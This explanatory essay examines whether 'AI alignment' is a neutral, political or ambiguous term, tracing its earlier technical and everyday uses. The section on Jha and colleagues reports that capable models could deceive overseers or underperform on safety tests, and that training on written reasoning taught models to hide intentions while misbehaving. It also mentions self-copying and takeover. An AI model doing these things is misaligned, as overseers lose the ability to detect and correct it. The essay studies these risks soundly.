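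Choosing between equal and proportional approval means deciding how much a minority can claim against a majority, which people have long argued about when designing parliaments. The developer also has to decide who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. Someone must then decide whether residents who want to abolish private landlords are a third side or a fringe.

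Stray writes that AI systems "can't and shouldn't be value-free", and he bases the rule on the equal dignity of the people who hold opinions, whatever the merits of the opinions. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue more generally that neutrality always involves taking a position. They argue that the idea of neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance, that the moderate middle is a political position like any other, and that doing nothing favours the stronger side. Their point about the middle doesn't affect maximum equal approval much, since an answer can present two extreme positions at full strength and satisfy the people who hold them. The point about tolerance does apply, because someone who thinks the other side's view deserves no hearing will reject the rule. Fisher and colleagues still want developers to approximate neutrality,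 which they think comes in degrees.

They also warn of "both-sidesism", in which a weak position looks as credible as a strong one because it gets the same space. There was a similar dispute in American broadcasting. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that the Fairness Doctrine of 1949 required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics complained of false equivalence, and many people believe the rule led broadcasters to avoid controversial topics. The rule took no side in any particular controversy, but people still opposed it as a government policy.

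There is some evidence that the rule can work. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph reached maximum equal approval most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5 per cent on average. People's approval of these balanced answers was less than 10 per cent lower than their approval of answers that agreed with them. So opponents on an issue can often agree about what a good answer looks like. However, the researchers didn't ask participants whether developers ought to follow the rule, and they covered only two-sided questions of value, not disputes about facts. Maximum equal approval is also a political choice, because adopting it means taking a position on how to treat people who disagree, even though it favours no side on an issue like rent control. Still,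 many more people could accept it than could accept an assistant that argues for one side.

### Does the argument prove too much?

"Accurate" and "efficient" also depend on standards that somebody has chosen. A thermometer is accurate if its error stays within a chosen tolerance. A court can be called efficient because it closes many cases per judge or because it spends little per case, and litigants with complicated disputes could do badly in a court judged by the first measure. If a word is political by definition whenever people may contest the standard behind it, these words are political by definition too, and "alignment" is not special in this respect.

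LaCroix would accept much of this. In his view, every metric in AI reflects a decision about what counts as good enough, which errors matter and to whom. This position is consistent, but it can't explain why alignment in particular has a political reputation.

A better reply is that the standards differ in kind. Once a doctor has decided to measure a patient's temperature, the correct reading depends on the patient's body, not on anyone's wishes. The target of alignment is usually someone's wishes, interests or moral beliefs, so choosing the standard means choosing whom to serve. This distinguishes alignment from accuracy and, to a lesser extent, from efficiency, but not from obedience or loyalty, which also require someone to serve. A word can have that requirement without being political every time someone uses it. A soldier's loyalty during a coup is a political matter, but a dog's obedience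 to its owner hardly ever is.

### Choosing a target and reporting one

Suppose a journalist writes that South's assistant is aligned with South, the company whose owners want the assistant to argue for abolishing the minimum wage. The journalist has named a target but hasn't ranked anyone's aims, as South's owners did. The second premise is about whoever chooses the target, and a speaker can call a system aligned without choosing what to align it with. The argument therefore shows that a completed use of "aligned" often refers to a choice somebody made, but not that the speaker makes or approves of that choice.

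The argument also doesn't show that any particular values are part of the concept, just as no particular address is part of the meaning of "letter", even though every posted letter needs one. The fourth premise applies only where groups contest the choice, so alignment could be non-political where they don't. LaCroix gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. Its objective is narrow, researchers can state it formally, and few people have a direct stake in it. He accepts that such systems lend themselves to being aligned without qualification.

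Defenders can reply that such cases matter little in practice. LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general and affect more areas of life and more kinds of people, since the people they serve will disagree more. When millions of people ask an assistant about wages, religion and their children, they will almost certainly disagree about what it should be aligned to. That is a good reason to treat the alignment of such assistants as political, but it depends on how people build and use them, not on the definition of alignment.

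Their other reply concerns the journalist's own words. LaCroix treats alignment as a matter of degree, so if South's assistant follows South's policy in 97 conversations out of 100, anyone who calls it aligned has decided that 97 is enough. Few people would object if the assistant merely left out the minimum wage in the other three. But if it gave three users dangerous medical advice that South had forbidden, a journalist who called it aligned would be judging how much those users matter. Needing a threshold doesn't make a word political, since "clean" needs one too, and a surgeon and a gardener will set it differently without any politics. Still, the judgement that 97 is enough is the speaker's own, unlike the choice of target. A journalist who doesn't want to make that judgement can report the figure and describe the three failures.

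## The view that the word has no single meaning

A journalist can report that South's assistant followed South's policy in 97 of 100 conversations. A colleague can accept that figure and still call the assistant misaligned. The colleague may mean that it makes its users more hostile to one another, or that South's methods would be dangerous in a more capable machine. On the third view, the two may be using different concepts.

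Some people who hold this view think "alignment" has several fairly definite meanings, while others think it has almost none. Another suggestion is that it has a reassuring public meaning and a narrow technical one, and that speakers can take advantage of the difference.

### Three concepts under one name

*Position* makes the fullest argument that "AI alignment" has several definite meanings. In it, Jha and colleagues sort uses of the term by what must agree with what.

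| Concept | What has to agree | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | An AI system's behaviour on tasks that people can measure | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | An outside standard, such as truthfulness or social cohesion |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals that a future, highly capable AI pursues | Goals that do not lead it to take control from people |

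An assistant that answers tenants' questions for a city housing office fails at task reliability if it gives the wrong notice period. Even if it gives the right one, it fails at social judiciousness if it discourages poorer tenants from making valid claims. Takeover avoidance has little to do with such an assistant, because it concerns future systems that might pursue long-term goals of their own and hide them until people could no longer interfere.

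The neutral view seems right about task reliability, which political opponents can check equally well. Social judiciousness is closer to the normative view. A system fails at it when its outputs "create, perpetuate, or exacerbate undesirable societal trends", and applying that test requires deciding which trends are undesirable. The definition of takeover avoidance also uses the word "undesirable", but Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover. People who dismiss the concern mostly find a takeover implausible, so they disagree about facts more than values. A factual dispute can still become political, as the one over climate change did, but not because of the definition.

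Jha and colleagues classify complaints about "woke" chatbots under social judiciousness, along with complaints that AI worsens inequality or expresses opinions out of line with the public's. A conservative who objects to a chatbot's progressive answers and a progressive who objects to its racial stereotypes are therefore using the same concept with different standards. The remedy depends on what caused the answers. A model may have picked up a slant from its training data, or a company may have built one in to win an election. Jha and colleagues would class the second case as malicious use.

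The classification is imperfect. The source cited for "woke biases" is a 2023 Washington Post article. According to its headline, Elon Musk had promised an anti-"woke" chatbot and things were not going as planned. If the chatbot gave answers its developer had tried to avoid, it also failed at task reliability, but readers can't determine this from the answers alone.

The paper's main claim is that progress on one concept can work against another. Language models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods fluently, and someone concerned with social judiciousness will want them to do it less because the falsehoods spread. But a model that hallucinates less is also more competent. If it had goals that conflicted with people's, a more accurate picture of its own situation could help it deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform on a safety test. Researchers worried about a takeover may therefore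 object to the improvement unless it comes with countermeasures.

This is so far only an argument. Jha and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how often reducing hallucinations increases the abilities needed for scheming, although Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites them as having shown that improving one notion of alignment can worsen another. Both papers also mention a different conflict, for which there is better evidence. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train them not to write anything alarming there. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. The reasoning then reads as the developer requested, but anyone watching for dangerous goals loses a warning sign.

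Jha and colleagues say that their list of three is incomplete. An earlier essay that drew on Jha's notes, Grietzer's *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (2024), lists six problems that different people call "the Alignment Problem", including how to make a system's reasoning intelligible and how to stop AI from eroding human agency.

### Alignment as an empty signifier

In *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023), Kirk and colleagues compare "alignment" to an empty signifier, a concept from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier can unite people with different demands because it specifies so little. For example, dockers who want higher pay and students who want a free press can march together for "freedom", as long as they don't have to decide which demand comes first.

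Kirk and colleagues think "alignment" plays a similar role for the hope that people and machines will get on well. Few people object to that hope, but they share no definition of it that could be put into practice. They agree only while the idea stays abstract, and collecting data for alignment training requires someone to make it concrete.

Kirk and colleagues classify such data in two ways. The first is whether researchers ask about one broad quality, such as which answer is better overall, or about specific ones, such as harmfulness. The second is whether researchers define the quality or let people judge for themselves, in which case the data describe those people's own opinions. Well-known datasets include examples of each combination.

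| | Researchers prescribe the meaning | People use their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Broad quality | OpenAI's summarisation data: raters chose the better summary, with detailed guidance from the researchers | Stanford Human Preferences: Reddit users' votes show which of two replies they preferred |
| Specific qualities | Google's LaMDA: raters checked a chatbot's replies against written definitions of qualities such as safety | Anthropic's red-teaming data: people tried to provoke harmful answers and decided for themselves how harmful they were |

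Suppose a developer wants her assistant to give fewer harmful answers about housing. If she defines harm herself, her opinion of rent control may influence the definition. If she lets raters decide what is harmful, the result may depend on whether she recruited tenants or landlords. Neither method is neutral, but a reader who knows which one she used knows whose opinions to ask about.

It is less clear whether "alignment" is an empty signifier, and Kirk and colleagues only draw an analogy. Sarivar (2025), in *User-Centered-Design as an Empty Signifier in the Context of Developing Digital Applications*, proposes four criteria for identifying one. An empty signifier has no stable definition, and people seldom reflect on the lack of one; its loose associations turn into an ideal; it helps to draw a line between political opponents; and it brings together diverse demands.

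"Alignment" only partly meets these criteria. It has no agreed definition, but researchers often complain about that. User-centred design, Sarivar's own subject, began with specific practices such as usability testing and became a general ideal. "AI alignment" partly went the other way, from a worry about future machines to particular methods of training chatbots.

The word helps draw a line between opponents. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a caricature of the field in which "Ethics", concerned with present discrimination, confronts "Alignment", concerned with extinction. They reject this caricature and note that some people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously. Grietzer reports "fights over linguistic real-estate", so groups with different demands seem to compete for the word at least as much as they unite behind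 it.

If "AI alignment" is an empty signifier, that suggests it became political through use. For Laclau, a signifier becomes empty by helping to hold a coalition together, and a word can gain or lose that role while its dictionary definition stays the same.

### A public meaning and a technical one

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, think "alignment" has too many meanings. They write that in public debate it suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values or goals. In technical work it usually means something much narrower, such as training a model on people's preferences or keeping it within set constraints.

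LaCroix and colleagues use the term "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while being able to deny having meant it. For example, a company might advertise its "most aligned model yet". A customer takes this to mean that the model is decent, but it gives the customer's son dangerous dieting advice. The company replies that it only meant that raters preferred the model's answers in a test, which may well be true.

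They distinguish glosslighting from an empty signifier, whose meaning becomes indeterminate. Glosslighting needs a word with several plausible meanings, so that different audiences can take up different ones. The company in the example can fall back on a technical meaning of "aligned" only because the word has a definite one. The two diagnoses could still be right about different speakers. For example, a minister who promises "aligned AI" in a speech may have no narrow meaning in mind.

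LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when its misleading effects are foreseeable and institutions reward people for the ambiguity, even if nobody intends to deceive. For example, an engineer may sincerely use "alignment" in its technical sense, the marketing department may repeat it, and investors may take it to mean far more than she did. LaCroix and colleagues compare this with a dogwhistle, a phrase that carries a coded message for part of its audience. Someone can repeat such a phrase without knowing its history and still help spread the message.

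Those who take this view still hold people responsible for misunderstandings of the word. A researcher who borrows an everyday word instead of coining a new one has made a choice, and once the public has misunderstood the word often enough, she cannot plausibly call the next misunderstanding an accident. In their view, scare quotes and footnotes don't excuse her.

The paper uses "strategic" inconsistently. Early on, strategic polysemy requires a speaker who intends to communicate distinct senses, but later it can occur even if every speaker sincerely means only one. The later version is more plausible for a large industry, though it makes "strategic" itself a rather misleading word.

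They also offer little evidence of what the public understands by "alignment". They quote newspaper headlines for "hallucination", but for "alignment" they cite two books and a philosophy article. The commenter who told Christiano that alignment had turned into enforcing the correct politics evidently didn't associate the word with moral harmony. A company that wants to reassure people like that commenter would do better to avoid the word.

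### When polysemy does harm

"Newspaper" can mean a printed copy or the company that publishes it, and nobody worries about the ambiguity. The situation nearly always makes the meaning clear, as when a customer asks a newsagent for a newspaper. When it doesn't, nobody gains much from the ambiguity.

A sentence about alignment can make sense under several meanings of the word, and the listener often knows too little to notice. Jha and colleagues give the example of the European Union's AI Act, which refers to "alignment with human intent" and to evaluating models with suitable tools, but doesn't separate the three concepts. Even if nobody exploits the ambiguity, an official who orders an alignment audit might get a test for demographic bias when she was worried that the model could copy itself to other computers. The test could be a good one, and she might never learn that it didn't address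 her concern.

People also compete to use the word because it has a good reputation. According to Grietzer, many mainstream AI researchers call their work alignment when it makes systems better at the tasks people give them. Researchers concerned with AI takeover reject this as "safety-washed" work on capabilities, though few of them would object if the word had no more prestige than "compatible".

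### Does a common core survive?

Jha and colleagues argue that no single ideal can unite the three concepts, because an intervention that serves one may damage another. They compare this to the impossibility of being red all over and green all over at once. But a conflict between targets doesn't show that a word has several meanings. A ship that gets closer to Lisbon may get further from Boston, and "close to" means the same in both cases. People in two towns mean different pubs by "the local pub", yet "local" isn't ambiguous. Jha and colleagues themselves begin by describing alignment as a relation of agreement, and each of their concepts specifies what agrees with what. They may be right that there is no single ideal, but the word could still refer to a single relation.

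Bristow and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls that fits this possibility. A concept, such as justice, is abstract enough for most people to share, while conceptions are rival, detailed accounts of it. They apply the distinction to AI safety, but their glossary treats alignment in much the same way. It describes alignment as the degree to which an AI system does what we want, where people contest "what we want". The word "we" already makes this more than a bare target, because somebody has to decide whom it includes.

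Some uses don't fit this core well. A commenter on Grietzer's essay objected that nobody can align language models with a person's goals, because the models have no goals. The commenter argued that a sword, however useful, isn't aligned with its wielder. In this usage, alignment means agreement between two sets of goals, so a tool that merely behaves as its owner wishes isn't aligned.

Großmann identifies a more serious difficulty. Some people call a system misaligned because it departed from a target, and others because it did harm. But an aligned system can do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may never harm anybody. People who infer misalignment from harm can nearly always say afterwards that the harm was "unintended", so misalignment can explain any failure.

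Großmann imagines an AI system inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People might reasonably have considered the system aligned with what they intended and knew at the time. If transformers later seriously harmed society, someone who judged by consequences could say the system had been misaligned all along. Großmann wants people to set the alignment target in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable when the person acted.

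The retrospective use is likely in political disputes. A party that loses an election in which millions of voters consulted a chatbot can call the chatbot misaligned without saying what it should have done differently. "Misaligned" then means little more than "bad for us" and no longer implies a failure to agree with a target. Other uses mostly keep the core meaning of agreement with a target, but that meaning also covers a door aligned with its frame, so it is too general to determine what a particular claim about an AI system means.

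### Proposals to qualify or replace the word

Jha and colleagues want researchers to say which artefact they are aligning and with what, and to use qualified terms such as "preference alignment", which describes a system whose preferences, or something like them, are desirable by some normative standard. Critics could then ask whether a model has preferences without also having to argue about takeover. But the qualified term does not specify the standard, so it is less precise than naming the target each time. A phrase such as "aligned with the developer's policy on campaign material" specifies whose wishes count, though it is usually too long for a headline.

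LaCroix and colleagues suggest that people talking to journalists and officials replace "alignment" with a literal description of how closely a model's outputs match the preferences of its developer or users. They add that speakers could simply refer to a software bug or a design defect. Such wording works well for task reliability but omits most of the other things "alignment" is used to mean. Even for task reliability, the phrase "developer or users" leaves open whose preferences count, which determines whether an assistant that refuses to write a campaign leaflet is working properly.

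Grietzer's essay goes further and sets out the case against the word made by the AI Objectives Institute, which studies AI together with the markets and institutions around it. The institute mainly objects to the singular phrase "the Alignment Problem". It says the phrase encourages people to treat one of the six problems as the key to the others without stating the theory that would justify doing so.

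Grietzer's main example is the view, which he associates with Berkeley researchers in the late 2010s, that teaching an AI human values would both prevent a takeover and secure a good future. He answers that people can treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends value, and that a system could understand human values perfectly without caring about them. Like Gabriel, he doubts that anyone can fully separate the choice of values from the technique for instilling them. He also objects that the Berkeley view ignores how companies and states will shape both the values and the technique.

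Grietzer is also wary of the obvious remedy, adding "institutional alignment" to the list, because it would suggest that good institutions work by getting people to carry out a purpose fixed beforehand. This objection is to what the word "alignment" suggests, whatever the target, and it is political because many people think institutions should let citizens keep arguing about what those institutions are for.

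The essay did not persuade all its readers. One thought "AI alignment" was a useful label for a family of problems, like "ethics", from which people can tell roughly what someone studies but not whether that person assigns donated organs or analyses moral language. Another agreed with the complaints but saw no better word and preferred to be more specific. That reader recommended the deliberately clumsy "AInotkilleveryoneism" for work on avoiding takeover, and a third reader replied that no journalist would take it seriously.

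Bristow and colleagues complain that "misalignment" can be a euphemism. If someone loses a job because of biased software, calling the software misaligned sounds far too mild. They also think the word suggests bringing two well-defined things into line, although people's preferences conflict and can be poor guides to their interests. Disadvantaged people, for example, may have learned to expect little, and a system that matched their stated wishes exactly would then serve them badly.

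They criticize the alternatives almost as severely. "Safety" is misleading if it covers only human extinction, because biased policing also threatens the safety of the people it affects. Using "ethics" as the name of one camp is misleading too, since concern for distant generations is also an ethical position. A new word would probably soon attract similar complaints. Stating what a system should be aligned with can at least remove the euphemism, since nobody would find it mild to say that hiring software is misaligned with the law against racial discrimination.

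## What "alignment" meant before it named an AI problem

In the early 1990s, machine-learning researchers were already using "alignment" for a kind of agreement between paired sentences. If the neutral view is right, people in the same field should have been able to use the word without making a moral or political claim. Papers on translation and classification from 1993 to 2014 are a test of this.

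### Links between words

*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, a 1993 paper by Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM, described five statistical models of translation. The group had a large collection of paired French and English sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, but did not know which words in each pair corresponded. They used "alignment" to mean a set of links showing which English word or words each French word came from. In one example, "And the program has been implemented" is paired with "Le programme a été mis en application". Their alignment links "program" to "programme" and "implemented" to all three words of "mis en application", and leaves "And" unlinked.

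Nobody observes these links, so the models treat the alignment as a hidden variable, which researchers can only infer from the data it helps to explain. Brown and colleagues gave every possible alignment some probability of being correct, even an absurd one that links all seven French words to "And". Six English words and seven French words can be linked in 2⁴² ways, or about 4.4 trillion. The models allow each French word at most one English source, which reduces the number to 823,543.

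The simplest of them, Model 1, ignores word order and relies on translation probabilities. Write t(f | e) for the probability that the English word e produces the foreign word f. If the English sentence consists of the words e₁, …, eₗ, the probability that f came from a particular word eᵢ is

t(f | eᵢ) / [t(f | e₁) + … + t(f | eₗ)].

The full model also adds an invisible "null" word to the English sentence to account for foreign words that have no English source. Without the null word, if the English phrase is "the house", its German translation is "das Haus", t(das | the) is 0.7 and t(das | house) is 0.05, then Model 1 links "das" to "the" with probability 0.7/0.75, or about 0.93, and to "house" with probability of about 0.07.

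The model learns numbers such as 0.7 from the sentence pairs alone. It starts by treating all translations as equally likely and calculates the probability of each link. It then counts each link in proportion to its probability, turns the counts into new translation probabilities and repeats the process. Suppose the only sentence pairs are "the house / das Haus" and "the book / das Buch". After one round, t(das | the) and t(das | house) are both 0.5. After two rounds they are 0.6 and 0.43, because "das" appears wherever "the" does, while "Haus" is increasingly linked to "house".

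The parliamentary text was often political, but the links between words and their translations were not. Another of the paper's examples pairs "Le reste appartenait aux autochtones" with "The balance was the territory of the aboriginal people", and links "appartenait" (belonged) to "was the territory". People can agree on that link even if they disagree about who owned the land.

### Who decides which links are correct

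Brown and colleagues thought it reasonable to argue that word alignments are inherent in any sufficiently large bilingual collection. Och and Ney (2003) were more cautious in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, calling the notion of correspondence between words subjective and especially hard for people to judge in idioms and free translations. They still needed a standard for comparing programs, so they used reference links that people had drawn by hand.

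Och and Ney, in *A Comparison of Alignment Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, had already set out the method in 2000. Annotators mark unambiguous links as "sure" and doubtful ones as "possible". Let S be the set of sure links, P the set of possible links (which includes all the sure ones) and A the set of links that a program proposes. The alignment error rate is

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|),

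where the vertical bars give the number of links in a set and ∩ picks out the links that two sets share. Suppose a sentence has four sure links and two more that are only possible. A program proposes five links, of which three are sure, one is only possible and one is in neither set. Its error rate is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or about 22 per cent.

Two people usually annotated each text. Och and Ney showed them where they had disagreed and asked them to improve their links where possible. The final reference kept a sure link only if both annotators had marked it, but kept a possible link if either had. A program that exactly reproduced one annotator's sure links would therefore score no errors, even if the other annotator had left some of them out. The error rate measures disagreement with people who were following particular instructions. On the Canadian text, with 1.47 million training sentence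 pairs, it was 25.9 per cent for Model 1 and 8.7 per cent for the best model.

Different annotation instructions can change the standard considerably. In *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, Fraser and Marcu (2007) used 484 French-English sentence pairs with 4,376 sure links, about 9 per pair. When they annotated 110 of the pairs again under guidelines that allow only sure links, they found 2,292 links, about 21 per pair.

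Fraser and Marcu also found that the error rate poorly predicted how well a translation system would work. Across alignments of varying quality, it accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in a standard translation score. A different measure, applied to the new links, accounted for 85 per cent. One fault of the error rate was that a program could score well by proposing very few links. Fraser and Marcu called this systematic advantage a bias, and recommended that researchers stop using the measure.

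A cautious program isn't always worse, though. Och and Ney observed that someone compiling a dictionary may want only the most reliable links, while a translation system benefits from as many correct links as possible. So which alignment is better depends partly on who will use it and for what. This resembles, on a small scale, the question of whose purposes an AI system should serve, except that dictionary-makers and engineers can simply use different programs.

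### Alignment as attention

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, made alignment part of a neural network. Earlier networks of this kind compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, and they translated long sentences badly. The new network keeps a separate list for each source word and decides how much of each to use whenever it writes the next word of the translation. It does so with these formulas:

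eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The index i is a position in the translation, and j is a position in the source sentence. The list hⱼ describes the source sentence with an emphasis on the words around position j, and sᵢ₋₁ is the network's internal state just before it writes word i. The function a, which the paper calls the alignment model, is a small neural network that gives a score, eᵢⱼ, for how well hⱼ and sᵢ₋₁ match. The second formula turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, with k running over all the source positions. The third blends the lists into one, cᵢ, using these weights, and the network chooses word i from cᵢ.

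If the network is writing "das" and scores "the" 2.64 higher than "house", the weights are 0.93 and 0.07, the same as in the Model 1 example. In Model 1, they are the probabilities that "das" came from "the" or from "house". Bahdanau and colleagues say their weights can also be read as probabilities, but the network mixes information from both words in those proportions. The alignment is also no longer a hidden variable, because the network computes it directly and learns to do so as it learns to translate.

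Mixing helps with phrases such as "the man", which becomes "l'homme" in French. "The" can become "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun, so "the" alone doesn't determine the translation. With mixing, the network can also give some weight to "man".

In a test of English-to-French translation that compared each program's output with a human translation, the new network scored 26.75 and the older design 17.82. Bahdanau and colleagues assessed the alignments differently, by plotting the weights for four sentences and reporting that the results agreed well with their intuition. The standard for a good alignment here was the judgement of three researchers who knew both languages.

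Attention later became a central part of the language models behind chatbots, although researchers now mostly call the weights "attention" rather than "alignment". A chatbot can compute these weights correctly and still be misaligned with its developer.

### Alignment with labels

In 2001, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, used the word for a problem in classification. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two examples are. A program that sorts examples with the help of a kernel needs those with the same label to count as similar, and Cristianini and colleagues wanted to check this before training the program. For m examples, they defined the alignment of a kernel with the labels as

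A = ⟨K, yy′⟩ / (m √⟨K, K⟩).

K is an m × m table whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of examples i and j. The list y contains the labels, each +1 or −1, and y′ is the same list written as a row. Multiplying the two gives the table yy′, which has +1 where two examples share a label and −1 where they don't. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in two tables. Dividing by m √⟨K, K⟩ removes the effect of the tables' size, so the alignment can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 when the similarities match the pattern of the labels exactly.

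Suppose a kernel compares three tissue samples, and a pathologist has labelled the first two malignant (+1) and the third benign (−1). Each sample has a similarity of 1 to itself. The first and second have a similarity of 0.8, the first and third 0.1, and the second and third 0.3. The top of the fraction is 3 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.1 − 0.3) = 3.8, and the bottom is 3 × √4.48, or about 6.35, so the alignment is about 0.60. If the pathologist relabels the second sample benign, the alignment falls to 0.28, although the kernel hasn't changed.

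Cristianini and colleagues also adjusted kernels to increase their alignment with known labels, and tested them on breast cancer data. When they used half of the examples for the adjustment, average alignment rose from 0.075 to 0.242 on those examples and from 0.084 to 0.181 on the rest. When they used only a fifth, it rose to 0.273 on those examples but fell from 0.081 to 0.034 on the rest, meaning the kernel agreed less with the held-back labels than it had before the adjustment.

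The formula can also give a useless kernel a high score. If 95 of 100 patients are healthy and 5 are ill, a kernel that assigns the same similarity to every pair of patients has an alignment of 0.81 with the labels, even though it can't distinguish one patient from another. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) uses a version that subtracts averages first, which reduces such a kernel to zero. The paper describes the resemblance between the two measures as only superficial.

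### Human standards without politics

Each of these uses of the word came with a standard of correctness, so researchers could be wrong about an alignment. People often supplied that standard, much as raters do in alignment training. Annotators drew the reference links, for example, and a pathologist labelled a sample. Relying on human judgement therefore isn't enough to make alignment moral or political. The annotators disagreed about idioms and function words, and no group in society had a stake in the answer.

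These papers support the neutral view, since they show that "alignment" could describe agreement with a standard without any moral or political target. But their neutrality depended partly on what researchers chose to align. Someone could apply the same kernel formula to data on people claiming benefits, whom officials had labelled "deserving" or "undeserving". Many people would object to those labels, and a high alignment would show only that the kernel matched the officials' labels.

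The targets also differed in kind, since these papers aimed to match a judgement about two sentences (a reference alignment) or about a patient (a diagnosis), whereas an assistant's target is usually somebody's wishes. So although the word had no political content in these papers, it could still have some when applied to chatbots, whether or not the AI term descends from these earlier uses.

### The everyday and political word

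Merriam-Webster's *Alignment* dates the first known use of "alignment" to 1742. In 1790 the surveyor William Roy used it for a line from which measurements could deviate horizontally or vertically. The word still has this physical sense in "wheel alignment."

Merriam-Webster also defines "alignment" as an arrangement of groups or forces, including political ones. The political use was well established before anyone applied the word to the goals of AI. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose first summit was held in Belgrade in 1961, brought together states that did not want to belong to either the American or the Soviet bloc. An Israeli party alliance founded in 1965 is known in English as "the Alignment". Political scientists describe voters as aligned with a party when they support it in successive elections, and call it a realignment when large groups of voters permanently change parties.

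The word also had moral uses. Language Log's *Alignment*, a 2025 post by the linguist Mark Liberman, suggests that the game Dungeons & Dragons helped spread it. In the original 1974 version, a character's alignment was lawful, neutral or chaotic, and in 1976 one of the game's creators added a second scale from good to evil. Having an alignment didn't make a character good, since a tyrant could be lawful and evil. According to a commenter on Liberman's next post, who was relying on memory, the term came from an earlier war game, where it showed which side a creature would fight for. If so, its meaning shifted from taking sides to moral character.

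Sociologists had a use that is closer to the AI one. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* quotes a 1976 paper by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt on "aligning actions", such as apologies, excuses and disclaimers. People use these to coordinate with one another, and also to repair a mismatch between what they have done and what their culture expects. Liberman thinks the second use is exactly what people now mean by AI alignment. It resembles value alignment, because the target is a set of social norms, but it fits Christiano's definition poorly, because an operator may want something that their own culture condemns. Someone who breaks a vase can also restore alignment in the sociologists' sense by apologising, while a developer whose robot keeps breaking vases would want to change its behaviour.

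Liberman also counted search results for research writing containing "alignment". They rose from 19,000 for 1970–74 to 1.22 million for 2010–14, then fell to 967,000 for 2020–24, so most of the growth came before the AI term became common. The counts are rough and combine every sense of the word. For the decade from 2005, the search returned more results for "alignment" than for the word "results", which is hard to believe of research papers.

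The everyday word therefore had a political sense well before the AI one, but describing someone as aligned in that sense differs from accusing a chatbot of political bias. People who say a trade unionist is aligned with a party mean that she supports it, without implying that she is wrong or should be neutral. People who call a chatbot biased mean that it favors one side when it shouldn't, often while its maker presents it as fair. The closest Cold War parallel is the complaint that some countries called themselves non-aligned while siding with one bloc. Critics said this of Cuba, which belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement while being a close ally of the Soviet Union.

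The word's connotations have also changed. Governments called themselves non-aligned to assert their independence, while AI researchers treat an unaligned system as a danger. Someone who knows the older political sense may reasonably hear "our model is aligned" and ask whose side it is on. The word reminded one commenter on Liberman's post of new tyres instead, and another of a manager who responded to a concern they raised at work with "I am totally aligned with you".

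## Whether human values were in the AI term from the start

In 2002 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium, *Safe Learning Agents*, on how to make learning machines safe to use. Its papers dealt with control systems, cars and monkeys, and one was titled "User-Agent Value Alignment".

Shapiro and Schachter (2002) took up the principal-agent problem from economics. An employer can motivate a salesman by offering him commission. They asked what to do when the principal is a user and the agent is a device that can sense and do only a few things, so it may not perceive what the user cares about. They proved that designers can always create the conditions the user needs to trust the device.

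Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (2003), explain the method. An agent has "structural" alignment if it can affect the user's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the user, only through features that also affect its own reward. Designers can then set the reward R for each situation x that the agent perceives equal to the user's expected utility U in that situation:

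R(x) = E[U | x].

The agent will then always choose the action the user prefers, which Shapiro and Gervasio call "functional" alignment.

Suppose the agent drives a car and its passenger gets carsick. The car can't sense nausea, but it can count its own lane changes, so the designers use those instead. The passenger rates a comfortable trip at 10 and a sick one at 2. If she is ill on half of the trips with many lane changes and a tenth of those with few, her expected utilities are 6 and 9.2. A car that receives those numbers as rewards will learn to stay in its lane. If the designers had left lane changes out of the reward, the car could have made her ill without losing any reward.

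"Value" here meant one user's preferences. Shapiro and Gervasio describe four simulated cars that ran the same driving program with different rewards. The "safe driver" lost reward for getting close to other cars, the "airport driver" for missing its target speed, and the "goldfish driver" for any manoeuvre that might upset a fishbowl. The "reckless driver" gained reward from near misses, so it could have been perfectly aligned with a thrill-seeking owner while frightening everyone else on the road. That alignment gave other motorists no protection. Only the rules on permitted actions, which the programmers had specified separately from the rewards, kept the car from ramming the one in front.

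### Russell's reply on Edge

Twelve years later Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the phrase for a much larger problem. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), published on the website Edge, had dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a kind of religious mythology, and Russell was among those who replied. He argued that a machine makes good decisions as judged by a utility function, which its designer presumably specifies, but that this function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", and that those values are very difficult to pin down. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford, quoted his argument at length.

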